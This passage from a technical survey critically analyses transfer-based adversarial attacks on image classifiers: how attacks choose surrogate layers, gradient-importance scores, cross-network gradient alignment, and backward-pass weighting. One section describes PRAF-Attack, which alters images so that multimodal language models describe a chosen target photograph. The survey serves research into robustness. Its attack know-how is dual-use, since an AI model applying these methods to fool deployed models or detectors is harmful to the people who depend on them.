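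With biases, the totals can differ. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, prove a conservation law for weights that includes the bias terms. Restated for feature maps, it is

Σ_i f_{k,i} · Δ_{k,i} + Σ_b b · ∂l/∂b = l

where the second sum runs over every bias b above layer k. Suppose the second layer of the first network in the table has a bias of −2. Its activation falls to 4 and the logit to 2. The totals are now 3 at the first layer and 2 at the second, and the difference comes entirely from the bias times its gradient, −2 × 0.5 = −1. An attacker who preferred the first layer for its higher total would be responding to a bias.

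Attribution along a path removes even this difference, because the exact shares that NAA approximates add up to the same total at every layer. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) calls a hidden neuron's share its conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that integrating gradients directly on the hidden layer gives the same values and is much easier to compute. The totals of NAA's approximate shares can differ between layers, but only because of approximation error.

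Averaging scores over a layer is worse than adding them, because the average depends on the layer's size. Tanaka and colleagues show for weights that if every layer has the same total score, a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its size. Pruning methods that delete the lowest-scoring weights across a whole network can therefore delete its largest layer entirely. Likewise, an attacker who averaged activation times gradient over features would be ranking layers by size. VGG-16's last convolution outputs 1/32 as many features as its first, so without biases its average would be 32 times as high for every image.

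### Scores that survive rescaling

A useful layer score must be unaffected by rescaling and still differ between layers. One candidate is the sum of the absolute values, Σ_i |f_{k,i} · Δ_{k,i}|. If an attack can change each activation by at most a fraction η of its value, the largest predicted fall in the logit is η times this sum. In the toy network, the score is 3 + 1 = 4 at layer k and 2 + 0 = 2 at the next layer, so layer k ranks higher.

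Another candidate score is the Euclidean length of the feature map times that of the gradient. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change this product, but rescaling single channels can. The product is 4.0 at layer k and 8.2 at the next layer, so an attacker using it would choose the next layer. In a network without biases, when the logit is positive, the product equals the logit divided by the cosine of the angle between the feature map and the gradient. It is therefore highest at the layer where the two are least aligned, and it isn't clear why perturbations made at that layer should transfer best. The attacker needs some further reason to prefer one score to the other.

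The absolute sum is also easy to inflate. Adding two copies of h₁ to the second layer of the toy network, connected to the logit with weights of 5 and −5, raises the absolute sum from 2 to 42. The copies cancel, so every output stays the same, and so does FIA's loss at that layer if it uses the raw gradient. A trained network is unlikely to contain exact pairs like this, but features that partly cancel are probably common.

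Inactive features cause a different problem. In the toy network, h₂ is zero and so adds nothing to the score, although its gradient of 2 is the largest in the layer and an attack could activate it. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation over many images would avoid this problem. The resulting score would estimate the effect of a typical change in the feature, and rescaling the feature would not affect the score. However, the pixel budget may be too small to produce a typical change, and features in some layers may be easier to change than those in others.

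Some evidence from outside transfer attacks favours scale-free scores over raw gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters in an Inception network with the highest conductance for each of 100 ImageNet photographs, and measured how far the logit fell when they removed each one. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with this fall, compared with 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for the average gradient along the path without an activation factor. They caution that removing one filter at a time favours activation times gradient. In a further test, removing an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance changed the prediction, whereas removing the ten filters with the highest average gradient changed it for only five photographs.

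Even a scale-free score can be a poor guide for comparing channels in different layers. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues tested activation times gradient as a pruning score. When channels from all layers were ranked together, its rank correlation with the measured effect of removing a channel was close to zero in some networks. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the correlation from 0.02 to 0.70 for a VGG-16 retrained on flowers, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet. The low correlations may be partly because the score averages over the positions in a channel, and VGG-16's first convolutions have 256 times as many positions per channel as its last.

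A third option is to ignore size and measure how consistently the gradient points in one direction across altered images. The 2026 attack on language models that accept images selects layers this way. Rescaling a whole layer does not change the cosine between two gradients at that layer, but rescaling individual channels can. Multiplying each feature's gradient by that feature's standard deviation would prevent this.

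### What the choice of layer changes in an attack

If gradient size does not determine how well a layer transfers, the choice of layer should affect the attack in some other way. The chain rule shows how, at least when FIA uses the raw gradient of the clean image as its weights. The derivation starts from the loss given by Wang and colleagues.

Let J_k(x) be the matrix of derivatives of layer k's features with respect to the pixels. When the attack has reached the image x_t, the gradient of its loss at the pixels is

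J_k(x_t)ᵀ Δ_k(x)

The choice of layer makes no difference at the first step, because x_t = x and the product is the input gradient of the logit for every k.

At later steps, J_k changes with the image while Δ_k stays fixed. The attack in effect replaces everything above layer k with a linear function, so the choice of layer determines how much of the network is frozen. If k is the logit, nothing is frozen and this is an ordinary iterative attack. If k is the input, the whole network is frozen, so every step goes in the same direction and ten small steps add up to one FGSM step on the logit. Attacks at two layers can differ only once a ReLU or a pooling choice between those layers switches.

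The toy network shows such a difference. Once an attack has pushed layer k to (0, 2), both ReLUs above it are off. An attack at the next layer stalls because h₁ and h₂ no longer respond to small changes below them. An attack at layer k keeps lowering a₁ and raising a₂. These changes no longer affect the surrogate's output, but they may help against a victim whose corresponding ReLUs are still on.

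FGSM often transfers better than I-FGSM, so perturbations made with a middle layer may transfer well partly because the method is a compromise between the two attacks, regardless of which features the layer represents.

With averaging, even the first step depends on the layer, because FIA takes Δ_k from masked copies but J_k from the image under attack. At the logit, averaging has no effect, because the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is always 1. At the input, the attack becomes a single step along an averaged input gradient. In between, the layer determines how much of the network's gradient the attack averages over the copies. The overall size of Δ̄_k still doesn't affect the attack.

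### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every logit can therefore change the logits' gradients without changing the predictions, the loss or the loss gradient. They conclude that individual logit gradients may carry little information about how a network distinguishes classes.

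Suppose the first network in the table has a second class with logit 0.2h, where h = 6 is the later activation. Subtracting 0.5h from both logits changes them from 3 and 1.2 to 0 and −1.8. Their difference is still 1.8, so the probabilities are the same. But the true class's logit is now zero for every image, and so are its gradients at both layers. FIA would therefore have no direction in which to perturb the image, while an attack on the cross-entropy loss would be unchanged. Scale-free scores would not help, because activation times gradient is also zero.

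Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a pretrained VGG-19 and added to every logit ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer. Heat maps based on the logit's gradient at the last convolution moved to the top left of the image, whatever the photograph showed, while those based on the softmax outputs did not change. A shortcut from a middle layer to the logits would alter the logit gradients at and below that layer but not above it, so it could also change how the layers rank by gradient size.

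Such a shift could arise unintentionally. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) note that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. Minimizing the loss does not remove a common shift, because the loss is the same with or without it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can remove it. Under plain gradient descent, the cross-entropy loss never changes the average of the final layer's weights over the classes, so weight decay gradually reduces this average towards zero. In networks trained this way, the common shift from the final layer is probably small.

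An attacker can also avoid the problem by using the difference between the true class's logit and the runner-up's, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. In the example, the gradient of this difference at the later layer is 0.3 both before and after the subtraction. The gradient of the loss works too, but it is very small when the network is confident in the true class, so an average over masked copies would give more weight to the copies where the network is less confident.

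### Trained networks and normalisation

One could still defend comparing raw gradient sizes, because attacks target trained networks rather than arbitrarily rescaled ones, and training may put the layers on roughly comparable scales.

There is some support for this. Tanaka and colleagues show that in a simple fully connected network, training with very small steps changes the sum of squared weights by the same amount in every layer, so the differences between layers stay the same. The squares of the first two weights are 1 and 9 in the first network of the table and 100 and 0.09 in the second, so such training could not turn one into the other. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers' squared weights also became more equal during training. But even equal weights would not make gradient size a measure of importance. If all three weights in the table's network had the same size w, the gradients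 would be w² at the earlier layer and w at the later one. For every image that activates the units, the earlier layer would score higher if w were above 1 and lower if w were below 1.

Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, moves the freedom to rescale into its own parameters without removing it. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. Multiplying the weights before it by ten has no effect on its output, so it blocks the rescaling in the table if the feature map comes after the normalisation. But γ and β can be rescaled instead. If both grow tenfold, the feature map after the ReLU grows tenfold and its gradient shrinks tenfold. If another normalisation follows the next convolution, it removes the factor and no other weights need to change, provided its stored mean and standard deviation are updated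 to match. In practice γ usually starts at 1, which gives channels similar scales at first, but training can change them.

Shortcuts constrain scale more firmly, because a ResNet block adds its input to its output and the two must have the same scale. Rescaling one block's output therefore requires rescaling the others joined to it by plain addition. This makes comparing gradient sizes between these blocks less arbitrary than comparing them between groups of blocks, where the shortcut has its own weights. The best ResNet layers in the previous section were in the third of the four groups, and finding that group would require comparing between groups.

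The best evidence for comparing gradient sizes between layers comes from later work on pruning. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) present a score that they say can be compared across all layers, including those with shortcuts. On ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, its rank correlation with the measured importance of channels exceeded 93%. To compute it, they multiply each channel by a gate fixed at 1, usually just after batch normalisation, and square the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, the gate's gradient is activation times gradient, summed over the channel's positions. Rescaling does not change the score. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change it either, because the score uses the loss instead of a single logit.

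Channels from different layers of a trained network can therefore be compared using a scale-free score instead of the raw gradient. But this score may be a poor guide to transfer, because it estimates how much a channel matters to the network that contains it. In the Intermediate Level Attack's results, the best layer for fooling the surrogate was never the best for transfer.

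## Whether different networks agree on which features matter

The case for importance-weighted attacks assumes that the victim depends on much the same features as the surrogate. *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) argues that networks with different parameters and structures concentrate on similar features. However, *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* lists drift in feature space as one of two reasons why perturbations fail to transfer.

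Networks can agree in part on which features matter. Heat maps that highlight the same object in several networks are the usual evidence of agreement, but they do not show how far the networks agree. A heat map shows only roughly where a network's support for a class comes from. An attack also has to push each value in the right direction. Suppose the gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0) in the surrogate and (1, 1, 0, 0) in the victim. Both networks depend on only the first two values, so a map of gradient size would look the same for both. An attack guided by the surrogate lowers the first value and raises the second, and the effects of these changes cancel in the victim. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 0, which correctly predicts that the attack fails.

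### Gradient alignment at the pixels

Gradients are easiest to compare at the pixels, because every network receives the same image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what the cosine means for an attacker. Suppose the attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance ε, and the loss is close to linear over that distance. Following the surrogate's gradient then raises the victim's loss by

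ε · ‖∇J_victim‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack computed on the victim itself would raise the loss by ε · ‖∇J_victim‖. Gradient alignment is therefore the share of the possible damage that carries over to the victim.

The measure changes slightly when the budget caps each pixel, because the best linear attack then uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The share of the damage that carries over becomes the fraction of the victim's total absolute gradient at pixels where the two networks' gradients agree in sign, minus the fraction where they differ. If the signs agree at pixels that carry 55% of the total, 10% of the damage carries over. That can be enough for the transfer attack to succeed. If a direct attack on the victim needs a budget of 1/255, the transfer attack needs 10/255, which is still below the usual 16/255.

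The formula also contains the size of the victim's gradient, so alignment can rank surrogates for one victim but cannot show which of two victims is easier to fool. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues call alignment a relative measure.

The experiments used small models, which in the first task had to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. The surrogates were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Surrogates and victims were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits. Pairs with higher alignment produced more similar perturbations, and their transfer attacks came closer to the error rate of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings held in a second task, in which the attacker adds up to 30 features to Android malware to get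 it past a detector. Strongly regularised surrogates were better aligned with the victims on average.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, measured alignment in deep networks during training. They saved a copy of each of five CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and tested perturbations from these copies on five fully trained victims. Perturbations from partly trained surrogates transferred best. For example, MI-FGSM perturbations from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 26.6%, while those from an earlier copy of that network reduced it to 5.6%.

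In all 25 pairs of surrogate and victim, the victim's accuracy tended to be lower at epochs with higher alignment. The correlations ranged from −0.95 to −0.99 with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate and from −0.53 to −0.84 with the other four surrogates. Alignment rose sharply after epoch 30, when the training schedule cut the learning rate, and transfer improved at the same point. But when transfer worsened again later, alignment barely fell in many cases.

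Miller and Vosoughi therefore added a second factor, the curvature of the surrogate's loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes around an image. Their regression for the victim's accuracy after the attack is

accuracy = −37.10 · s + 28.76 · s² + 4.25 · c + a constant for each surrogate architecture

where s is alignment and c is curvature. It accounts for 68% of the variation. Raising alignment from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the predicted accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by 1.1. The largest effect that alignment can have in this formula is about 12 points, well short of the 21-point difference for GoogLeNet.

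The study shows association, not cause, because alignment, curvature and transfer all change together as a network trains. The p-values (below 0.001) also call for some caution, since successive copies of one network are not independent observations. Miller and Vosoughi measured alignment on clean images, but the analysis behind ILPD found that alignment falls as an attack proceeds.

### From the pixels to inner features

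The gradient at the pixels combines how the pixels affect a layer's features with how those features affect the output. Networks can be similar in one of these respects and differ in the other.

Agreement about which features matter is not enough for transfer, because the perturbation must also change the victim's version of the feature. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every natural photograph, and one network computes a feature from the first pixel while another computes its own from the second. The two features are equal on every photograph, and if both networks give them the same weight, the layer gradients are equal too. But the networks' gradients at the pixels have a cosine of 0, and a perturbation of the first pixel has no effect on the second network.

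Two networks can also have the same pixel gradients but different layer gradients. Suppose one network has the features (x₁, x₂) and the logit 2x₁, so its layer gradient is (2, 0). A second network computes the same features in the opposite order and has the same logit, so its layer gradient is (0, 2). Their pixel gradients are identical, but their layer gradients have a cosine of 0. The order of channels in a layer is arbitrary, so comparing two networks' layer gradients entry by entry means little until the features are matched, for example by correlating their activations over many images. A direct test of the gradient view's premise would match the features and then compare their importance. Input gradients can't replace this test, but they have an advantage for predicting transfer because they reflect both how pixels affect features and how features affect the logit.

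In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared feature vectors from five convolutional networks on three image datasets. They fitted a low-dimensional map to the surrogate's vectors, placed the victim's vectors on the same map, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. This distance correlated at −0.56 with the victim's accuracy under a single-step attack. Dale and colleagues conclude that shared features are associated with successful transfer.

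The paper's results suggest the opposite. It defines lower accuracy as a more successful attack, so a negative correlation means that attacks did better where the two clouds were further apart. The accuracies also depend on how well each victim did before the attack. In the paper's worked example, with ResNet as the surrogate and MobileNet-v3 as the victim, distances of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.22 corresponded to accuracy drops of 10%, 11% and 7%, which is too little data to show a trend. The method also pads shorter vectors with zeros and compares them position by position, as if the features came in the same order in every network.

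### A direct comparison of importance estimates

The supplement to *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* directly compares importance estimates from different networks. Diversity attribution uses the same loss as FIA and also averages gradients over altered copies of the image. But it splits each copy into blocks and alters the blocks in different ways, such as dropping pixels, masking patches and adding Gaussian noise. If this removes more of what is specific to the surrogate, estimates from different networks should become more alike.

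The supplement tests this with four networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. For each pair, it takes the cosine between the two networks' estimates, using diversity attribution, the aggregate gradient of the Random Patch Attack, and the neighbourhood attribution of an attack called NEAA. The printed values are multiplied by 100, so a printed 11.9 is a cosine of 0.119. These are the averages on the ordinary scale:

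| Importance estimate | Pairs of Inception networks | Pairs with ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood attribution | 0.084 | 0.072 |
| Aggregate gradient | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| Diversity attribution | 0.114 | 0.088 |

Individual cosines range from 0.065 to 0.119. By Demontis and colleagues' first-order argument, a cosine of 0.1 means that a small change chosen using one network's weights does a tenth of the damage to the other network that a change chosen using its own weights would do. Values this low fall far short of showing that networks share their critical features, if sharing means that they give individual features similar ranks and the same signs.

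The cosine between networks is low but still higher than chance. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 entries and 0.002 for the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image. The networks therefore agree to some extent, and with a large perturbation budget, the label can change even if only a small share of the damage transfers. Networks with a low cosine may also agree more broadly, for example on which part of the picture matters.

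It is less clear which quantities the cosines compare. The supplement places the comparison at the output layer, because the arrays there have the same size in every network. If this means the logits, the aggregate gradient would be the derivative of the true class's logit with respect to all the logits. That derivative is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others in every network, so every cosine would be exactly 1. This does not match the reported values, which must come from another layer or another quantity. They may compare input gradients, which also have the same size in all networks that take images of the same size. In any case, the cosines do not describe the middle layers that these attacks disturb, where the channels have no common order across networks.

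The method with the highest agreement also transferred best, and the one with the lowest agreement transferred worst. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three methods, which also differ in other ways. The differences in agreement look real. A cosine should be the same in both directions, but the printed values differ by up to 0.006, presumably because each calculation drew new random alterations. The averages for successive methods differ by about twice that.

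### Important patches in vision transformers

*TESSER* assumes that networks agree more at meaningful image patches than at background ones. A vision transformer turns each patch into a vector called a token, and *TESSER* defines alignment for each token as the cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients with respect to that token.

*TESSER* does not measure this alignment, which would be difficult for the networks in its experiments because two transformers have no common coordinates for their tokens and the convolutional victims have no tokens. It supports the claim with citations to interpretability work and with heat maps for the wrong label that the victim gives to the perturbed image. These heat maps fall mostly on the object. In the FIA supplement, heat maps for the true label drifted off the object, and the supplement treats that drift as the sign of success. The two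 results don't conflict, because the maps concern different labels, but they show how easily heat maps can fit the claim that an attack has hit important features.

The assumption in *TESSER* does not imply its theorem that giving more weight to meaningful tokens brings the surrogate's total gradient closer to the victim's. Suppose the gradient for an object token is (1, 0) in both networks, a cosine of 1. For a background token, it is (0, 1) in the surrogate and (1, 2) in the victim, a cosine of 0.89. The assumption holds, and the totals (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction. Doubling the object token's weight changes the surrogate's total to (2, 1) and lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.95.

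The weights themselves raise a further problem. *TESSER* takes the length of a token's vector as a sign of its importance and multiplies the token's gradient by

s_i = 0.5 + λ(1 − α_i)

where α_i is the length rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is between 0.4 and 0.65. The longest token therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and the shortest gets between 0.9 and 1.15. This favours the tokens that the method regards as unimportant, although the text describes the opposite.

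The attack nevertheless transfers well. Across four transformer surrogates, it fooled ordinary convolutional networks 74.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% for ATT, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. If the code follows the printed formula, these results count against the explanation. Much of the success may also come from other parts of the method, which blurs the image at every step and cuts off gradients through the attention modules of late layers. The paper acknowledges that the link between gradient sensitivity and transfer lacks formal theoretical backing.

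### Conditions that favour agreement

Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike in ways an attacker can use. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained ordinary and adversarial versions of four small architectures, including DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. They used these eight surrogates to attack sixteen larger victims, half of them adversarially trained, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image.

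Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates reduced ordinary victims' accuracy to 26.6% on average, compared with 32.9% for those from ordinary surrogates. The gap was much larger for adversarially trained victims, whose accuracy was 13.2% with adversarially trained surrogates and 48.1% with ordinary ones. These victims had trained against perturbations of only 2/255, so low accuracy at 16/255 is to be expected, but the larger budget doesn't explain the gap, because both kinds of surrogate used it.

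To explain this, Awad and colleagues looked at attributions for individual pixels. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 gives weight to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one gives more weight to feather texture and patches of background. They infer that robust models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, so a perturbation that damages those parts for one model also works on the others.

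The experiment is good evidence that the adversarially trained models are better surrogates, since both groups contain the same architectures, but it is weaker evidence about why. Awad and colleagues did not measure how similar different models' attributions are, or change the attributions while holding other properties fixed. Adversarial training may also smooth the loss, and Miller and Vosoughi's regression links lower curvature to better transfer without reference to meaningful features. The training recipes also differ, since the ordinary models came pretrained from TensorFlow's library and Awad and colleagues trained the robust ones themselves.

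Related architectures also favour transfer. Awad and colleagues found that perturbations made on even ordinary surrogates transferred well to larger networks in the same family, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 or from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7. The importance estimates in the table above fit this pattern, since the Inception networks agree more with one another than with ResNet-152. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, all three attacks also fooled ResNet-152 less often than they fooled the other two Inception networks. However, ResNet-152 is the only network in this comparison from outside the Inception family, and it could simply be harder to fool. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture also cannot count on having a related surrogate.

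Averaging over altered images probably helps too, and varied alterations seem to help more than uniform ones. In the diversity attribution experiments, each alteration applied alone to the whole image transferred less well than the mixture, which also had the highest cosines. But all three estimates in the cosine comparison are averages, so it does not show how closely the raw gradients of the clean image would have agreed.

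The cosines can also rise because the estimates contain less sampling noise. An average over a limited number of random copies contains some of this noise, which is independent between networks and lowers the cosine. Reducing it would therefore increase agreement even if the estimate kept all of the surrogate's own features. To separate the two effects, one could add copies until each network's estimate stops changing, then check whether varied alterations still give the higher cosine.

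## Which layer transfers best, and whether gradients predict it

No published study appears to have ranked a surrogate's layers by gradient size and compared the ranking with a layer sweep. The claim that gradients identify the best layer therefore rests on indirect evidence, mostly from sweeps that did not record gradient sizes and from attacks that adjust gradients layer by layer for other reasons.

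### Ranking layers by gradient direction

The closest published method is PRAF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. The attacker alters an image so that a language model that accepts images describes it as if it were a different, chosen photograph. The surrogates are five image encoders (networks that turn images into vectors), including three versions of CLIP.

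PRAF-Attack scores each candidate layer by the cosine between two pixel gradients, both computed for the same clean image. The first is the gradient of a loss that measures how far the layer's average patch vector is from the target's. The second is computed from the final outputs of all five encoders together. Rescaling a whole layer does not change this cosine, so the score avoids the main problem with comparing raw gradient sizes.

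A high score means that pushing the layer's features towards the target would also push the encoders' outputs towards it. Because the output gradient here averages over five encoders, a high score may partly reflect features that the encoders share, and not only how closely the layer is tied to the surrogate's output. This distinction matters because Inkawhich and colleagues found that the layers most closely tied to the surrogate's output were not the best for transfer.

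PRAF-Attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth, on the grounds that neighbouring layers are often redundant. This worked better than using the top three. In a test on 100 image pairs and five victim models, removing the layer-selection component cut the average targeted success rate from 81.4% to 62.8%, a larger drop than removing either of the other two components caused.

The ablation does not show how well the score predicts transfer, because the version without layer selection seems to use no intermediate layers. The drop may therefore show only that intermediate layers help. A direct test would attack each layer alone and correlate the layers' scores with their success rates. The paper also describes the ranking in two ways. The method section uses the cosine between gradients, while the discussion of the ablation refers to the cosine between the clean and target images' features,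 which would involve no gradient.

### What the layer sweeps found

Wang and colleagues ran FIA at different layers of Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and found that middle layers transferred best.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* reports that, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, attacks on the middle stages Mix4a and Mix5b transferred best, but attacks on the deep stages Mix6a and Mix7a were best at fooling Inception-v3 itself. The Intermediate Level Attack showed the same pattern. This is a problem for any layer score based on the surrogate's logit, because the score could favor layers that are best for fooling the surrogate over those that transfer best. Both papers show these results only in charts, without exact values.

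*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the broadest layer sweeps. Like the Activation Attack, its method moves an image's features towards those of a photograph from the target class. The Activation Attack compares the two feature maps position by position, so a dog on the left of one photograph counts as far from the same dog on the right of another. Gao and colleagues instead compare statistics that ignore position. One version compares the feature vectors at every pair of positions, and another, which takes less computation, matches each channel's mean and variance.

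They used 5,000 images, 20 steps and a perturbation budget of about 18/255, with four networks that took turns as surrogate and victim. The target label was either random or the one with the second-highest confidence, which is much easier to reach. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, their strongest version succeeded 6.1% of the time with random targets and 38.0% with the second-highest-confidence label.

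The table compares their best layers with the layers that FIA and NAA use. FIA and NAA are untargeted.

| Surrogate family | FIA and NAA | Gao and colleagues, random target | Gao and colleagues, second most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1st of 11 mixed blocks | 6th of 11 | 9th of 11 |
| VGG | 7th of 13 convolutions (VGG-16, FIA only) | 13th of 16 convolutions (VGG-19) | last pooling layer (VGG-19) |
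| ResNet | end of the 2nd of 4 groups (ResNet-152) | 5th of 6 units in the 3rd group (ResNet-50) | 2nd of 3 units in the 4th group (ResNet-50) |
| DenseNet-121 | not used | 14th of 16 layers in the last block | 12th of 16 layers in the last block |

Gao and colleagues report that deeper layers of DenseNet-121 transfer better, while the other three surrogates have "optimal middle layers". "Middle" is loose here, because with the second most likely label as the target, their best layers are about 80% to 90% of the way through the candidate layers. In that setting, the best Inception-v3 layer is Mix7a, one of the two stages that the NAA paper classes as deep and describes as overfitting to the surrogate.

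The last column is somewhat uncertain, since an appendix to the paper lists the random-target layers as the best for the second most likely label too. The appendix is probably mistaken, because its result for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 is identical to one that the main text attributes to the 12th layer of the last block, not the 14th.

Part of the difference between FIA and the statistic-alignment attack may come from their goals. To make the victim output a particular label, a targeted attack has to build up features of that class, and these may become distinct only late in the network. An untargeted attack can use any sufficiently harmful disturbance.

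An attack's goal does not fully explain which layer transfers best, because the best layer also differed among three targeted attacks on DenseNet-121. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack worked best at early and middle layers, the Feature Distribution Attack at the end of the third block, and statistic alignment near the end of the fourth. For a given image, the gradients of DenseNet-121's logits are the same whichever attack is used, so a layer ranking based on them alone cannot be right for all three. It might still work for one family, such as importance-weighted attacks.

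The victim seems to matter less. Inkawhich and colleagues, and later Gao and colleagues, found that each surrogate's curve had a similar shape for every victim. The main exception is the Intermediate Level Attack, whose best layer on ResNet-18 changed with the victim when the guide came from FGSM.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern outside photography. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, they attack classifiers of point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Their loss combines the classification loss with a feature map weighted by its gradient, much as in FIA. They swept the four convolutional layers of a surrogate, DGCNN, which computes features from each point and its neighbours, and the second layer transferred best.

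Pang and colleagues give the usual explanation for this, that the first layer has not yet learned the critical features and the third and fourth are too specific to the surrogate, but they did not measure either property across the layers. In a separate experiment with PointNet, another point-cloud classifier, as the surrogate, adding the weighted feature term to the classification loss raised success against DGCNN from 0.2% to 37.5%. The term therefore helps a great deal, but without a comparison to an unweighted feature term, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the gradient weights.

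### Searching for weights along the backward pass

Some attacks change how much each layer contributes to the pixel gradient. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, leave the surrogate's predictions alone and alter only the backward pass. A ResNet block outputs z + f(z), where z is its input, so its derivative is 1 + f′(z). Their method uses

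1 + γ · f′(z)

with a separate γ between 0 and 1 for each block. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary gradient, and at γ = 0 the gradient passes only through the shortcut. They treat convolutions in a similar way, by splitting each one into a fixed part that acts as a shortcut and a remainder scaled by γ. They also add alternative paths around the ReLUs.

These weights can change the direction of the attack. Suppose the gradient at two pixels is (1, 1) through the shortcut and (0, −2) through the block. The ordinary gradient is their sum, (1, −1). With γ = 0.1, the sum is (1, 0.8), so the attack moves the second pixel in the opposite direction.

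Xu and colleagues choose the weights for each surrogate with an optimiser that tests 2,000 sets. It scores each set by how often a one-step attack on 256 images fools a separate validation network, normally VGG-19. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the full attack then fooled Inception-v3 83.8% of the time, compared with 23.5% for I-FGSM.

The final layers usually received small weights. The weights in between were irregular, although the small ones did not cluster in neighbouring layers. Xu and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with attacks on specific intermediate features. The small final weights support the view that late layers are specific to the surrogate. But the irregular weights may reflect real differences between modules, or the optimiser may have found one of many combinations that work about equally well. Repeating the search from different starting points would help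 distinguish these explanations.

The weights are also weak evidence of gradient size. A small γ means that the attack works better when it discards most of the gradient through a module, however large that gradient is. If the last modules had the largest gradients, the search would have given small weights to exactly the layers that rank highest by gradient size. The paper does not report gradient sizes, so we can't tell whether this happened.

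In one ablation, the surrogate, ResNet-50, also served as the validation network. The average success rate over all victims was 80.4%, compared with 83.9% when VGG-19 was the validation network and 29.4% with random weights. A score computed entirely on the surrogate can therefore be a good guide to transfer, at least for choosing weights along the backward pass.

This seems to conflict with the layer sweeps, where the best layer for fooling the surrogate was not the best for transfer. The one-step attack may account for the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it regularises the search, so the search overfits less to the validation network. It also measures the effect of using the whole perturbation budget at once, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

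### Amplifying the middle of the network

An ensemble attack uses several surrogates. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, combine convolutional networks with vision transformers, which often rely on different parts of an image. When they covered the regions that a ResNet-18 heat map marked as important, accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. Their attack, NAMEA, therefore computes one gradient from an ordinary attack and another after covering the marked regions with noise. It adds the two, using the second only outside the marked regions.

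In convolutional surrogates, NAMEA amplifies the second gradient as it passes through the middle third of the network. For layer l of L, the factor is

λ(l) = λ₁ + λ₂ · L / l, for l between L/3 and 2L/3

where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The factor falls from λ₁ + 3λ₂ at the start of this range to λ₁ + 1.5λ₂ at the end, so earlier layers get more amplification.

Zou and colleagues assume that middle layers transfer best but do not test this. They justify the scaling factor by citing earlier findings, including those from the Intermediate Level Attack, that intermediate features of convolutional networks are more transferable. The factor depends only on a layer's position, not on the size of its gradient.

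It is also unclear whether the scaling emphasises middle-layer features. In a network that is a simple chain of layers, multiplying the gradient at any layer by a constant multiplies the whole pixel gradient by the same constant, without changing its direction. The scaling then only gives the second gradient more weight when NAMEA adds it to the first, as a single multiplier on the second gradient would. In a network with shortcuts, the scaling can also change the balance between a block and its shortcut, as in the path search, depending on where the code applies it.

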